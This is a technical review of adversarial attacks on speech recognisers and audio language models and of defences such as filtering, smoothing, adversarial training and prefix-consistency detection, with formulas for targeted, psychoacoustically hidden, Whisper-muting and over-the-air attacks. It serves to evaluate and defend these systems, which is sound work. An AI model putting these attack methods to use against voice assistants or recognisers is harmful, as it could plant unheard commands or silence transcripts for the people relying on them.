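# Signal smoothing and adversarial training as defences for speech recognition, and the evidence on their limits

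## Speech recognition, adversarial audio and how a defence is tested

Automatic speech recognition (ASR) software turns recorded speech into text for dictation programs, captioning services and voice assistants. Nearly all current recognisers are neural networks trained on large collections of recordings and transcripts. An attacker can make such a network output words that nobody spoke by adding a small, carefully calculated signal to a recording, while a listener still hears the original sentence. Researchers call the altered recording an adversarial example and the added signal a perturbation. Olivier and Raj (2021) give examples of the possible harm in *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition*. A voice assistant could reveal private information in response to a command its owner never spoke, or a platform could reject a harmless recording because its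 software transcribed it as hateful.

Most proposed defences either clean or smooth the signal before it reaches the recogniser, or train the recogniser on adversarial audio. Many did well in the papers that introduced them but failed against attacks designed with the defence in mind, so how a team tests a defence matters about as much as the defence itself.

### From waveform to text

A digital recording is a list of numbers, each giving the height of the sound wave at one instant. At the common rate of 16,000 samples per second, a three-second command becomes 48,000 numbers. Most recognisers split this list into short overlapping windows and calculate how much energy each window holds at each frequency. The result is a spectrogram, a picture of the sound with time along one axis and frequency along the other. These calculations are differentiable, as are those in the rest of the model,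 so anyone with a copy of the model can work out how a tiny change in any of the numbers would change the output.

Recognisers differ in how they get from the spectrogram to letters. Amodei, Anubhai and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Speech 2*, pass it through convolutional layers, which respond to local patterns, and then through recurrent layers, which carry information forwards and backwards in time. At each time step the network outputs a probability for every letter, for the space and the apostrophe, and for an extra symbol called the blank. There are many more time steps than letters, and nobody has marked which step belongs to which letter. Connectionist temporal classification (CTC) gets round this with a collapsing rule: merge repeated symbols, then delete the blanks. The sequence "c c a blank t t" collapses to "cat", and a blank between two l's keeps the double letter in "hello". The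 probability of a phrase $p$ is the sum over all the sequences $\pi$ that collapse to it,

$$\Pr(p \mid x) = \sum_{\pi \to p} \; \prod_i f(x)^i_{\pi_i},$$

where $f(x)^i_{\pi_i}$ is the probability that the network gives to symbol $\pi_i$ at step $i$. The CTC loss is the negative logarithm of this sum. Training lowers the loss for the correct transcript. An attacker can use exactly the same loss with a different transcript.

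Whisper, a family of recognisers from OpenAI, has an encoder and a decoder. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, trained it on 680,000 hours of audio from the internet, cut into 30-second segments. The encoder $E$ turns the spectrogram $A$ into a series of internal vectors, $h = E(A)$. The decoder then produces the text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. In the notation of *Improving Rare-Word Recognition of Whisper in Zero-Shot Settings* (2025), the probability of the next token is

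$$p_i = P(y_i \mid y_{<i}, h, c),$$

where $y_{<i}$ stands for the tokens so far and $c$ for a few control tokens that set the language and the task. In a CTC model each time step gets its own prediction. In Whisper each token depends on the ones before it, so one wrong word early on can pull the rest of the sentence after it.

### How an attacker finds a perturbation

Training a network uses gradients, which measure how the loss would change if each parameter changed slightly. An attacker leaves the parameters fixed and computes the gradient for the recording instead, to find whether raising each audio sample slightly would increase or decrease the loss. This requires white-box access, meaning that the attacker can read the model's parameters. A black-box attacker can only submit recordings and observe the output, or compute the perturbation on one model and try it on another, which is called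 a transfer attack. Researchers usually test defences against white-box attackers because they are the hardest to stop.

An untargeted attack is meant only to spoil the transcript. Its objective is

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(f(x+\delta),\, y),$$

where $x$ is the recording, $y$ the correct transcript, $f$ the recogniser, $L$ its loss and $\delta$ the perturbation. The condition under the "max" means that no single sample may move by more than $\epsilon$. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard way to look for such a $\delta$. It repeats one small update,

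$$\delta \leftarrow \Pi_\epsilon\big(\delta + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}\, \nabla_\delta L(f(x+\delta), y)\big).$$

Each step moves every sample a distance $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss, and the projection $\Pi_\epsilon$ then brings any sample that has passed the limit back to it. PGD-500 repeats this step 500 times. A single step of size $\epsilon$ is the older fast gradient sign method. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) restarted PGD from up to 100,000 random points around the same image and reached almost the same loss each time. They took this as evidence that an attacker who uses only gradients will not do much better than PGD.

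In a targeted attack the attacker chooses the transcript. Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, showed that this works for whole sentences of the attacker's choice. They solved

$$\min_\delta \; \|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot \ell(x+\delta,\, t) \quad \text{such that } \mathrm{dB}_x(\delta) \le \tau,$$

where $t$ is the chosen text, $\ell$ is the CTC loss for that text, $c$ sets the balance between a quiet perturbation and a convincing one, and $\tau$ is a cap on loudness. The attack begins with a generous cap. Whenever it finds a perturbation that works, it lowers the cap and carries on, until it can find no quieter solution.

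"Audio Adversarial Examples: Targeted Attacks on Speech-to-Text" tested an attack that makes a recogniser output a chosen text. The target was Mozilla's version of DeepSpeech, the predecessor of DeepSpeech 2, and the test used 100 recordings with ten random target texts for each. Every attempt produced the exact target transcript. The perturbation was on average 31 decibels below the speech, roughly the difference between a person talking and the background of a quiet room. Each example took up to 5,000 gradient steps and about an hour on a single consumer graphics card. Single-step attacks failed because the loss dropped at first but stopped falling well before the target text appeared.

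Untargeted attacks on speech recognition are a harder test of a defence than targeted ones, because keeping the transcript correct is harder than blocking one particular sentence. Carlini and Wagner thought untargeted attacks mostly uninteresting, since turning "sentence" into "sentense" helps nobody. That seems right from the attacker's side, but it means a defence tested only against targeted attacks has passed only the easier test.

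The early perturbations were faint, but people could hear them. Psychoacoustic masking changes where the attacker puts the sound. A loud tone makes quieter tones at nearby frequencies inaudible, and MP3 encoders save space by discarding what the ear would miss anyway. *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding* (2018) used the same hearing thresholds to hide a perturbation. Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, then did it against Lingvo, an encoder-decoder recogniser. For each short window of the recording they computed a threshold $\theta_x(k)$, the level below which the speech drowns out any other sound at frequency $k$, and added a penalty to the attack:

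$$\ell_\theta(x,\delta) = \frac{1}{\lfloor N/2 \rfloor + 1} \sum_{k} \max\{\bar p_\delta(k) - \theta_x(k),\, 0\}.$$

Here $\bar p_\delta(k)$ is the level of the perturbation at that frequency and $N$ is the window length. The penalty is zero wherever the perturbation stays under the threshold. Minimising all the terms at once was difficult, so the attack first finds a small perturbation that produces the target text, as Carlini and Wagner did. It then drops the size limit and pushes the perturbation under the threshold. During this stage, it increases the penalty's weight while the attack still works and reduces it when the attack stops working.

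All 1,000 of their examples produced the target text. In a listening test, 80 people recruited online reported background noise in 23% of the masked examples, 19% of the untouched recordings and 66% of the examples made with Carlini and Wagner's method. But when listeners heard an attacked and an untouched version together and had to pick the more natural one, they picked the untouched one 66% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

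### Measuring the damage

The usual measure of a transcript is the word error rate (WER). One counts the words that the recogniser substituted ($S$), deleted ($D$) and inserted ($I$), and divides by the number of words in a reference text ($N_W$):

$$\mathrm{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N_W} \times 100\%.$$

A transcript of attacked audio can sensibly be compared with two references, the words actually spoken and the attacker's target text. Suppose a speaker says "please turn the kitchen light off" and the attacker wants the system to transcribe "please open the front door now", which also has six words.

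| Situation | Output | WER against the spoken words | WER against the attacker's text |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | please turn the kitchen lights off | 17% (1 of 6) | – |
| Attack, no defence | please open the front door | 67% (4 of 6) | 17% (1 of 6) |
| Attack, with a defence | peas turn the chicken lied of | 67% (4 of 6) | 83% (5 of 6) |

The 17% in the top row is the clean WER, the error on speech that nobody has attacked. Most defences raise it, so users get more recognition errors even when there is no attack. The other figures measured against the spoken words are ground-truth WER, which a defender wants low. The last column is target WER, which a defender wants high. In the bottom row, the defence stops the front door from opening, but the kitchen light stays on and the ground-truth WER is as bad as with no defence. A team that reported only target WER could still call this defence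 a success.

WER can exceed 100%. If someone says "stop" and the recogniser outputs "stop the car right now", it has made four insertions against one reference word, for a WER of 400%. Some researchers cap the figure at 100%, as Olivier and Raj did in 2021, and others do not. Radford and colleagues found that standardising the text before counting errors could cut the WER by up to half on some datasets, often because of a quirk in the reference transcripts, such as a space inside contractions. WERs from different papers may therefore not be comparable.

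The size of a perturbation usually comes as a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), in decibels:

$$\mathrm{SNR} = 20 \log_{10} \frac{\|x\|_2}{\|\delta\|_2}.$$

The two norms measure the overall strength of the speech and of the perturbation. The perturbation has $10^{-\mathrm{SNR}/20}$ times the amplitude of the speech, so a higher SNR means a fainter perturbation. Its amplitude is about 3% of the speech's at 30 dB, 10% at 20 dB and about 32% at 10 dB. As a rough guide, Olivier and Raj (2022), in *Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks*, take 20 dB as the level at which noise does not yet interfere with understanding and 30 to 40 dB as imperceptible.

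They add that both marks are approximate. This is because of masking. A perturbation under the loud parts of the speech can be fairly strong and still go unheard, while a weaker one in a pause is easy to notice. Carlini and Wagner's decibels compare the highest peak of the perturbation with the highest peak of the speech, so their −31 dB means that the perturbation's peak is about 2.8% of the speech's, not that the SNR is 31 dB. SNR compares energy instead, and a single click has a high peak but very little energy, while a steady hiss has a low peak but a lot of energy.

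### Cleaning the signal and training on attacks

Cleaning defences put a processing step $g$ in front of the recogniser, so that the system computes $f(g(x))$ instead of $f(x)$. The step should leave ordinary speech nearly unchanged, $g(x) \approx x$, but damage the perturbation. It might be a filter, a coarser rounding of the samples or MP3 compression. Purification goes further and rebuilds the speech with a generative model. Randomised smoothing adds random Gaussian noise to the input, usually several times over, and combines the resulting transcripts. All of these methods are used in the hope that perturbations are fragile, and there is some evidence that they are. Carlini and Wagner found that random noise too weak to disturb normal recordings made their examples lose the target text. But in the same paper they made examples that survived such noise by allowing about 10 dB more distortion,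 and others that survived MP3 compression by allowing about 15 dB more, which is roughly three times and five and a half times the amplitude. Cleaning can often be added to an existing recogniser without retraining, but whatever removes a perturbation may also remove some of the speech.

Adversarial training changes the recogniser. Mądry and colleagues wrote its aim as two nested problems,

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y) \Big],$$

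where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $\mathcal{S}$ for the set of perturbations that the attacker may use. The inner problem is the attack: find the allowed perturbation that hurts most. The outer problem is training: choose parameters for which even that perturbation does little harm. In practice one runs PGD on each batch of recordings and then updates the model on the attacked recordings with their correct transcripts. When the process starts from a model that already works, it goes by the name of adversarial fine-tuning. If the inner maximum really were small for every recording, no perturbation in $\mathcal{S}$ could do much. However, PGD only estimates that maximum, and the formula makes no promise about perturbations outside $\mathcal{S}$. There is also the cost. Each PGD step needs its own pass forwards and backwards through the network, so ten steps make training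 about eleven times as expensive. Olivier and Raj (2021) gave the long computing time of strong speech attacks as a reason why few people had tried this on recognisers.

*Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026), a study of attacks on Whisper and related models, sorts the defences it tests into these same two groups. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) describe a third group for images, which uses a separate detector to reject suspicious inputs. Detectors are also used for speech, and some of them reuse a cleaning step by checking whether cleaning the signal changes the transcript.

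### Testing against an attacker who knows the defence

Suppose a team puts MP3 compression in front of a speech recogniser, computes perturbations against the recogniser alone, and finds that compression removes nearly all of them. The finding is correct, but it applies only to attackers who do not know about the compression. An attacker who learns of it can account for it when computing the perturbations, which is called an adaptive attack. The value of a defence depends mostly on how well it withstands adaptive attacks.

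Including the defence is not always straightforward, because some defences spoil the gradient. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) noticed that a model can appear robust when harmful perturbations still exist but the attacker's usual method no longer finds them. They described three ways this happens. A defence may contain a step with no usable derivative, such as rounding. It may be random, so the gradient changes from one run to the next. Or it may chain so many computations together that the gradient becomes vanishingly small or extremely large. They examined nine image defences from a leading 2018 machine learning conference, all claimed to withstand white-box attacks, and found that seven relied on one of these effects. Their adapted attacks broke six of the seven completely and one in part. The adversarial training of Mądry and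 colleagues was one of the two defences that did not rely on these effects.

Randomness is the easiest of these to deal with. If the defence adds fresh noise each time, the attacker draws many samples of the noise, computes a gradient for each and takes the average. The method is called expectation over transformation, and it works because the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients:

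$$\nabla_x \, \mathbb{E}_{t}\big[L(f(t(x)), y)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{t}\big[\nabla_x L(f(t(x)), y)\big],$$

where $t$ is one random draw of the transformation. Olivier and Raj (2021) averaged 16 gradients per step when they attacked their own noise-based defence. At an SNR of 35 dB the averaging raised the ground-truth WER from 29% to 34%. Five points is not a collapse, but a test with the plain attack would have credited those points to the defence. Qin and colleagues used the same averaging for a different purpose, to make perturbations survive echoes. They averaged over simulated rooms, and the attack then succeeded more than 60% of the time in simulated rooms it had not met before, where their examples without the averaging had always failed.

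Steps without a derivative call for another trick. Imagine a defence that rounds every sample to the nearest multiple of 256. Nudge a sample by 1 and the rounded value usually stays put, so the gradient is zero and PGD has nowhere to go. But the rounded recording still resembles the original, and the attacker can exploit this by treating the rounding as if it did nothing. The straight-through estimator runs the recording forwards through the real defence and then, on the way back, replaces the derivative of $g$ by 1:

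$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x=\hat x} \approx \nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x = g(\hat x)}.$$

In backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), the attacker computes gradients by replacing a non-differentiable step in the system with any smooth function that behaves roughly like it. Each gradient is slightly wrong, but the errors tend to cancel over many iterations. Athalye and colleagues stressed that the replacement should be used only on the backward pass. When they also used it on the forward pass, the attack became many times weaker or failed outright, presumably because it then targeted a slightly different system.

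Some defences do withstand adaptive attacks. *Keep It Real* (2025) tested image defences that pass a picture through a learned compressor before classifying it. One compressor, Hyperprior, held up well against attacks that used its own gradients, but its accuracy collapsed under the straight-through method. Compressors designed to produce realistic-looking pictures lost only a little accuracy under the same attacks, a difference that a non-adaptive test would not have revealed.

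Gradients can also disappear unintentionally. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) studied classifiers that read marks on voting ballots. Some were so confident that they output exactly 1 for one answer and 0 for the other, and the limited precision of computer arithmetic then made the gradient zero. The models looked robust until the researchers changed the attack's loss function. Something similar may affect speech models. Olivier and Raj (2022) ran Carlini and Wagner's attack on several recognisers trained on LibriSpeech, a large collection of audiobook readings. The attack reached its target in 91% of cases against a recurrent CTC model, at an average SNR of 23 dB, but in only 66% against an encoder-decoder built on the same encoder, at 14 dB. Olivier and Raj suspected that the encoder-decoder's extra depth was obscuring the gradient rather than making the model more robust.

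Athalye and colleagues list symptoms that should make a reader suspicious of a good result:

- A single-step attack beats one with many steps.
- A black-box attack beats a white-box attack.
- Random guessing finds adversarial examples that the gradient missed.
- A larger perturbation does no more damage than a smaller one.
- Some inputs survive even when the attacker may change them without limit.

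The last of these is the most informative, because an attacker with no limit on changes to the audio could replace the recording altogether. If an attack still fails without that limit, it must be faulty.

The results of even a properly adapted attack depend on its settings, including the number of steps. Carlini and Wagner allowed 5,000 steps, while Olivier and Raj (2021) ran PGD for 50. Too few steps make any defence look stronger than it is. This risk is greatest when the gradients are approximate, because BPDA often needs more steps than an ordinary attack. The safest practice is to keep adding steps until the result stops changing, which is why Athalye and colleagues used between 100 and 10,000.

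The size limit can change a result even more. Olivier and Raj (2021) attacked an undefended DeepSpeech 2 whose clean WER was 8%. PGD raised the WER to 63% at 35 dB, to 89% at 30 dB and to their cap of 100% at 25 dB. Testing only at 35 dB would therefore give quite a different picture of a recogniser, defended or not, from testing only at 25 dB. A curve over several levels is much more informative than a single number. Carlini and Wagner's attack has no fixed limit and grows the perturbation until it works, so how loud the perturbation had to become is a more useful measure than whether the attack succeeded. For this undefended model, the level was 27 dB.

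Finally, the number of recordings limits how precise a result can be. Strong attacks are slow, and both of Olivier and Raj's papers ran the slow ones on only 100 utterances. If an attack succeeds on 50 of 100, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 40% to 60%. With 1,000 utterances and the same success rate, it would run from about 47% to 53%. WER pools many words and so looks more precise, but errors tend to cluster within an attacked sentence, so the number of sentences still matters. A difference of two or three points between two defences on 100 utterances may well be due to chance.

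These problems have been known since 2018 and still recur. Carlini and colleagues counted more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis showed to be ineffective. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), reviewing mostly image work, still finds a cycle of new defences and adaptive attacks that break them. It names adversarial training and certified smoothing (randomised smoothing with a mathematical guarantee) as the approaches that have withstood such attacks. However, adversarial training lowers accuracy on clean inputs and does not carry over to other types of attack, and the guarantees of smoothing usually cover only perturbations smaller than people can perceive. Researchers in a neighbouring field made the same mistake by using fixed attacks to test defences meant to stop people from reconstructing a model's training data. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks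 Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) showed that simple adaptive changes to the attacks recovered substantially more of the data.

Teams skip adaptive tests partly because each defence needs a new attack, but writing these attacks is becoming easier to automate. *AutoAdvExBench* is a benchmark that gives AI agents a defence's paper and code and has them write an attack. In its conference version, the best combination of 2025 agents broke 37% of real research defences for images and 87% of simplified versions written as exercises.

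## Filtering the waveform: local smoothing, quantisation and low-pass filters

Filters are the easiest way to clean a signal, since they need no training. *Characterizing Audio Adversarial Examples Using Temporal Dependency* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2018) tested several, which worked fairly well against attacks that took no account of the filter but failed against attacks that did. The paper also proposed a method for detecting attacked recordings, but other researchers broke that method in 2020.

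### How the filters work

Local smoothing replaces each sample with the mean or the median of the samples around it. The window holds the sample $x_i$ and $K-1$ neighbours on each side, so $2K-1$ samples in all:

$$\tilde x_i = \mathrm{median}(x_{i-K+1}, \dots, x_i, \dots, x_{i+K-1}).$$

With $K=3$ the window spans five samples. Suppose these are 200, 210, 220, 230 and 240, and an attacker raises the middle one by 90, to 310. The sorted window is now 200, 210, 230, 240, 310, so the median filter outputs 230, only 10 away from the original 220. The mean would be 238, because averaging spreads the spike out instead of discarding it. But if the attacker raises all five samples by 30, both filters output 250 and the whole perturbation remains. Smoothing only removes what changes quickly from one sample to the next. At 16,000 samples per second, five samples last about a third of a millisecond.

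Quantisation rounds every sample to the nearest multiple of some number $q$. This removes most small changes to the waveform but enlarges those that move a sample across a rounding boundary. With $q=256$, 382 rounds to 256 and 387 rounds to 512, so a change of 5 becomes a change of 256.

Down-sampling the signal from 16 to 8 kHz and then reconstructing it removes everything above 4 kHz. A low-pass filter removes high frequencies without changing the sampling rate. Yang and colleagues also trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses short pieces of sound and rebuilds them.

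### Attackers who ignore the filter

The first target was a classifier for one-word commands such as "yes" and "stop". A genetic algorithm, which mutates candidate perturbations and keeps the best ones, made the classifier output the attacker's word 84% of the time. A median filter with $K=4$ (seven samples) cut this to 2.7%. Rounding sample values to multiples of 256 cut it to 2.1% and lowered accuracy on ordinary recordings only from 89.2% to 89.0%. Against CommanderSong, an attack that hides spoken commands in songs, the median filter cut success from 100% to 4%, or one recording out of 25.

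The result for the word classifier is weaker than it looks. Rounding returned only 63.8% of the attacked recordings to the right word, even though the attack's changes were very small compared with the rounding step of 256. The attack moved no sample by more than 5, so only about 4% of samples could round to a different value, assuming the samples are evenly spread.

Carlini and Wagner's attack on DeepSpeech was a harder test. Yang and colleagues used 50 recordings from LibriSpeech and 50 from Common Voice, Mozilla's public collection of recorded speech. The table gives the word error rate (WER) measured against the words actually spoken.

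| Filter | LibriSpeech, clean | LibriSpeech, attacked | Common Voice, clean | Common Voice, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.1% | 102.8% | 27.5% | 95.9% |
| Median of seven samples | 3.6% | 35.1% | 27.0% | 73.6% |
| Down-sampling to 8 kHz | 11.8% | 41.2% | 31.2% | 69.6% |
| Rounding to 256 | 3.5% | 29.1% | 42.9% | 70.7% |
| Rounding to 1,024 | 30.7% | 36.6% | 62.4% | 70.0% |
| Autoencoder | 30.0% | 99.4% | 57.6% | 76.5% |

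The median filter reduced WER to 34% of its value under attack on LibriSpeech and 77% on Common Voice. The gap is partly due to the many errors DeepSpeech makes on Common Voice even without an attack, which no filter can repair. With those clean errors subtracted for both datasets, about 32% of the increase in WER caused by the attack remains on LibriSpeech and 68% on Common Voice, so the filter did work less well on Common Voice. Even on LibriSpeech, the filtered WER of 35.1% is more than ten times the WER without an attack.

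Rounding more coarsely helped only up to a point. At $q=1{,}024$ the attacked WER on LibriSpeech was 36.6%, but the clean WER was already 30.7%, so the rounding itself was causing most of the errors. A language model, which favours likely sequences of words, also reduced DeepSpeech's errors. Without it, the WER on attacked LibriSpeech recordings after median filtering rose from 35.1% to 57.9%.

### Attackers who know the filter

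Attacking through these filters took only small changes. Averaging and down-sampling are differentiable, so the attacker can compute gradients through them directly. A median filter always outputs one of its input samples, so the attack passes the gradient back to that sample and ignores the others. For rounding, Yang and colleagues built the perturbation out of whole steps of size $q$, which rounding leaves in place:

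$$\min_\delta \; \|q\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot \ell(x + q\delta,\, t).$$

Here $\delta$ counts the steps, and the other symbols are those of Carlini and Wagner's attack. The next table shows how often the attack reached its target text on 50 recordings from each dataset, and how loud the perturbation's peak was relative to the speech's peak.

| Filter | Success, LibriSpeech | Success, Common Voice | Peak level, LibriSpeech | Peak level, Common Voice |
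|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary attack) | – | – | −36.1 dB | −35.7 dB |
| Median of seven samples | 98% | 96% | −23.6 dB | −23.4 dB |
| Down-sampling to 8 kHz | 92% | 90% | −21.4 dB | −20.9 dB |
| Rounding to 256 | 98% | 100% | −11.0 dB | −9.5 dB |

The filters stopped almost no attacks, but they forced the attacker to make the perturbation louder. The median filter required an increase of about 12 dB, or four times the amplitude. Rounding required 25 dB or more, which brought the perturbation's peak to roughly 30% of the speech's. Yang and colleagues write that the ear can ignore the increase. That is hard to believe for rounding, where the perturbation is louder than the −15 to −45 dB range they cite as tolerable. However, their attack moved samples in full steps of 256 when moving them just past the nearest rounding boundary would often be enough, so a better attack would probably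 be quieter.

Some filters do not make attacks harder. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) re-tested an image defence that compresses each picture before classifying it. Once the attack accounted for the compression, it needed to change a median of 14.8 pixels, compared with about 15 for an undefended model.

### Comparing the start of a recording with the whole

Yang and colleagues therefore turned to detection. Their check transcribes the first part of a recording, usually the first half, and compares the result with the beginning of a separate transcript of the whole. In ordinary speech the two nearly agree. For example, one full recording was transcribed as "then good bye said the rats and they went home", and its first half as "then good bye said the raps". An attacked recording that produced "this is an adversarial example" in full gave "thes on adequate" for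 its first half. The attacker had tuned the perturbation to work on the complete recording, so it failed when the recording was cut.

The usual score for a detector is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the detector rates a randomly chosen attacked recording as more suspicious than a randomly chosen ordinary one. A score of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The check scored 0.930 on LibriSpeech and 0.936 on Common Voice. A small recurrent network that Yang and colleagues trained for the same job scored 0.645 and 0.712.

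They then tried three adaptive attacks. Perturbing only the first half of the recording worked 2% of the time. Attacking the two halves separately failed because joining them changed the transcript. The third attack optimised the whole recording to produce the target text and its first part to produce the start of that text. When attacker and defender both cut at the halfway point, the AUC fell to 0.607, not much better than guessing. When the defender picked a random cut between 20% and 80% of the recording, the AUC was 0.889.

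In Yang and colleagues' tests with a random cut, the AUC fell from 0.889 when the attacker prepared for one cut point to 0.785 with three and 0.734 with five. This gives some reason to doubt their conclusion that the check resists adaptive attacks, especially when the cut is random.

The check failed completely in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. The clue was a symptom from Athalye and colleagues' list: the original attacks sometimes failed even with no limit on loudness. The new attack minimised

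$$L(f(x'),\, t) + L(f(x'_{\text{pre}}),\, t_{\text{pre}}),$$

where $x'$ is the attacked recording, $x'_{\text{pre}}$ its first part and $t$ the target text. The text $t_{\text{pre}}$ is the beginning of the target, with as many characters as the recogniser currently outputs for the first part. Using the target here matters. If the attack instead pushed the first part towards the recogniser's current full transcript, which is still wrong for most of the search, the two terms would work against each other.

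The attack had to succeed with cuts at 25%, 50% and 75% simultaneously, and in practice it then also worked with the random cuts in between. It produced the target text and evaded the detector every time. The median perturbation size was 46 on the 16-bit scale, against 41 with no defence, a difference of about 1 dB. The filters had required a far larger increase, although the experiments are not directly comparable.

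*Generating Robust Audio Adversarial Examples with Temporal Dependency* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, also 2020) describes an attack that got past the check without including it in the loss. The attack limits each sample's perturbation to 20% of that sample's value, so the perturbation follows the shape of the speech and nearly vanishes in pauses. The check's AUC was 0.524 with a cut at one half but 0.770 at two thirds, so this attack was less reliable.

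Zhang and colleagues compared these figures with an AUC of 0.930 for the older attack. That number matches Yang and colleagues' result on DeepSpeech, but the new attack ran on Wav2letter+, a convolutional recogniser, so some of the drop may come from the change of model. A convolutional network uses a limited stretch of sound for each letter, so cutting off the end of a recording may change the transcript of its beginning less.

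Liu and Ditzler (2020), in *Adversarial Audio Attacks that Evade Temporal Dependency*, built another attack that directly controls the consistency between parts of the recording, and it was also much harder to detect. *WaveGuard* (2021), which proposes a different way of comparing transcripts, describes the prefix check as ineffective.

### A sound that silences Whisper

All the attacks so far need a new calculation for each recording. *Muting Whisper* (2024) introduced a universal one, a 0.64-second sound that makes Whisper output nothing when an attacker plays it before any speech. Whisper finishes each transcript with a special end-of-text token, and the attack looks for a sound $a$ that makes this the very first token:

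$$\max_{\|a\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; \sum_i \log P(y_1 = \text{end of text} \mid a \oplus x^{(i)}).$$

The sum runs over many training recordings $x^{(i)}$, and $\oplus$ prepends the sound to each. The resulting sound made Whisper output no transcript more than 97% of the time.

Wong and Shen (2025), in *Whisper Smarter, not Harder*, tested two simple filters against a version of this sound with a quarter of the original's maximum amplitude. They used the tiny English version of Whisper to transcribe recordings of TED talks. With no filter, every transcript was empty.

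The first filter was mu-law compression, which telephone systems use to fit speech into fewer bits:

$$\mu(x) = \mathrm{sign}(x)\, \frac{\ln(1 + \mu|x|)}{\ln(1+\mu)}, \qquad \mu = 255.$$

Every transcript was still empty, whether or not Wong and Shen decompressed the signal afterwards. This is expected because the compression formula amplifies quiet sounds much more than loud ones. A peak of 0.005, the limit for the muting sound, becomes about 0.15, while a speech peak of 0.3 becomes only about 0.78. Decompression reverses the change exactly unless the signal is rounded in between, and the paper's formulas include no rounding step. The experiment may therefore be weak evidence about real 8-bit telephone audio.

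A low-pass filter with a 7 kHz cutoff did better, reducing the share of empty transcripts from 100% to 35% with almost no effect on unattacked speech. But the WER on attacked speech was still about 80%, compared with 56% for filtered speech without the muting sound. Nearly every transcript was empty with a 7.5 kHz cutoff, and 55% were empty at 5 kHz, more than at 7 kHz even though the filter removes much more of the signal. If the filter worked simply by removing the attack's high frequencies, a lower cutoff should not do worse. Wong and Shen ran most experiments only once, so some of this pattern may be chance.

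The attacker did not know about either filter. A low-pass filter is differentiable, so an attacker could easily retrain the sound through it, and the defence still needs to be tested against this. Using a different recogniser from the one attacked may be a better defence for now. In Wong and Shen's experiments, a sound trained on the small version of Whisper never silenced the tiny version, and the reverse also failed. *Muting Whisper* suggests transcribing with several different models as a defence, but also reports that an attacker can train one sound against more than one Whisper model.

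### Playing the attack through a speaker

An attacker who cannot alter a file may still play adversarial noise near someone's phone. The speaker, the room and the microphone then change the noise before any filter does. In *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World*, Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues (2025) studied this with Qwen2-Audio, a language model that accepts sound as input. They computed a four-second noise that made the model output "Hey Qwen", played it from a Chromebook and recorded it on an iPhone.

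To survive the trip, the noise needed special preparation. During the optimisation, Sadasivan and colleagues shifted it in time, added random noise and masked random frequency bands. Without the masking, the recorded version never worked. With masking and time shifts it worked 70% of the time, and with all three changes 100%. They then applied kinds of processing that the attack had not prepared for:

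| Processing | Success with the original file | Success with the iPhone recording |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Sample rate × 0.8 or × 1.2 | 100% | 0% |
| Sample rate × 0.6 or × 1.4 | 0% | 0% |
| Noise reduction at 75% | 100% | 100% |
| Noise reduction at 100% | 70% | 0% |
| EnCodec, a neural audio compressor, at 24 kbps | 50% | 0% |
| EnCodec at 12 kbps or less | 0% | 0% |

A mild change of sample rate stops the attack when it has been played aloud and recorded, but not when it is supplied directly as a file. Playback seems to leave the attack with little tolerance for further changes. Testing only on files could therefore underestimate how well a filter protects a phone in a room. These results deserve little weight, though, because they come from one noise and ten outputs per setting, and they do not cover the effect of the processing on ordinary speech.

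The attacker also didn't know about these defences, and Sadasivan and colleagues expect that one who did could get around them. Time shifts, for example, had stopped the noise from working until they included shifts in the optimisation. *Never Stop Speaking* (2026), on speech language models, and *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR* (2026), on recognisers, give the same warning about filters and compression in general.

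### AudioShield: filters against a changed voice

Sometimes people attack a speech recogniser to protect themselves. Jin, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Whispering Under the Eaves*, built AudioShield to stop eavesdroppers from automatically transcribing private calls. In this case, the eavesdropper has a reason to filter the signal.

AudioShield does not add noise to the waveform. An encoder $\mathcal{E}$ turns the speech into a compact internal code, the system adds one fixed perturbation $\delta$ to that code, and a decoder $\mathcal{D}$ turns the result back into sound:

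$$x' = \mathcal{D}(\mathcal{E}(x) + \delta).$$

Jin and colleagues trained $\delta$ on DeepSpeech 2 and tested it on commercial recognisers that they could not inspect. They counted a recording as protected if its character error rate, calculated like WER but on characters, was at least 50%. Without a filter, 90.6% of recordings were protected on Google's service and 77.8% on Amazon's.

Averaging over seven samples left AudioShield's protection unchanged at 91.0% on Google's service and raised it to 89.5% on Amazon's. Protection fell from 80.1% to 74.8% on the service of the Chinese company iFlytek, and from 81.1% to 80.5% on that of Alibaba, also Chinese. Down-sampling to 10 kHz did not help the eavesdropper much either, and protection was between 82% and 91% on all four services. Jin and colleagues give no error rates for filtered speech without AudioShield, so it is unclear how many of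 the remaining errors the filters caused.

These filters failed even though AudioShield's training had not included them. The likely reason is that smoothing removes rapid changes between neighbouring samples, while AudioShield changes the speech sounds themselves. Those changes also reduce sound quality. Listeners rated the protected speech 2.9 out of 5, and an automatic quality measure gave it 2.5, against 4.0 for untouched speech.

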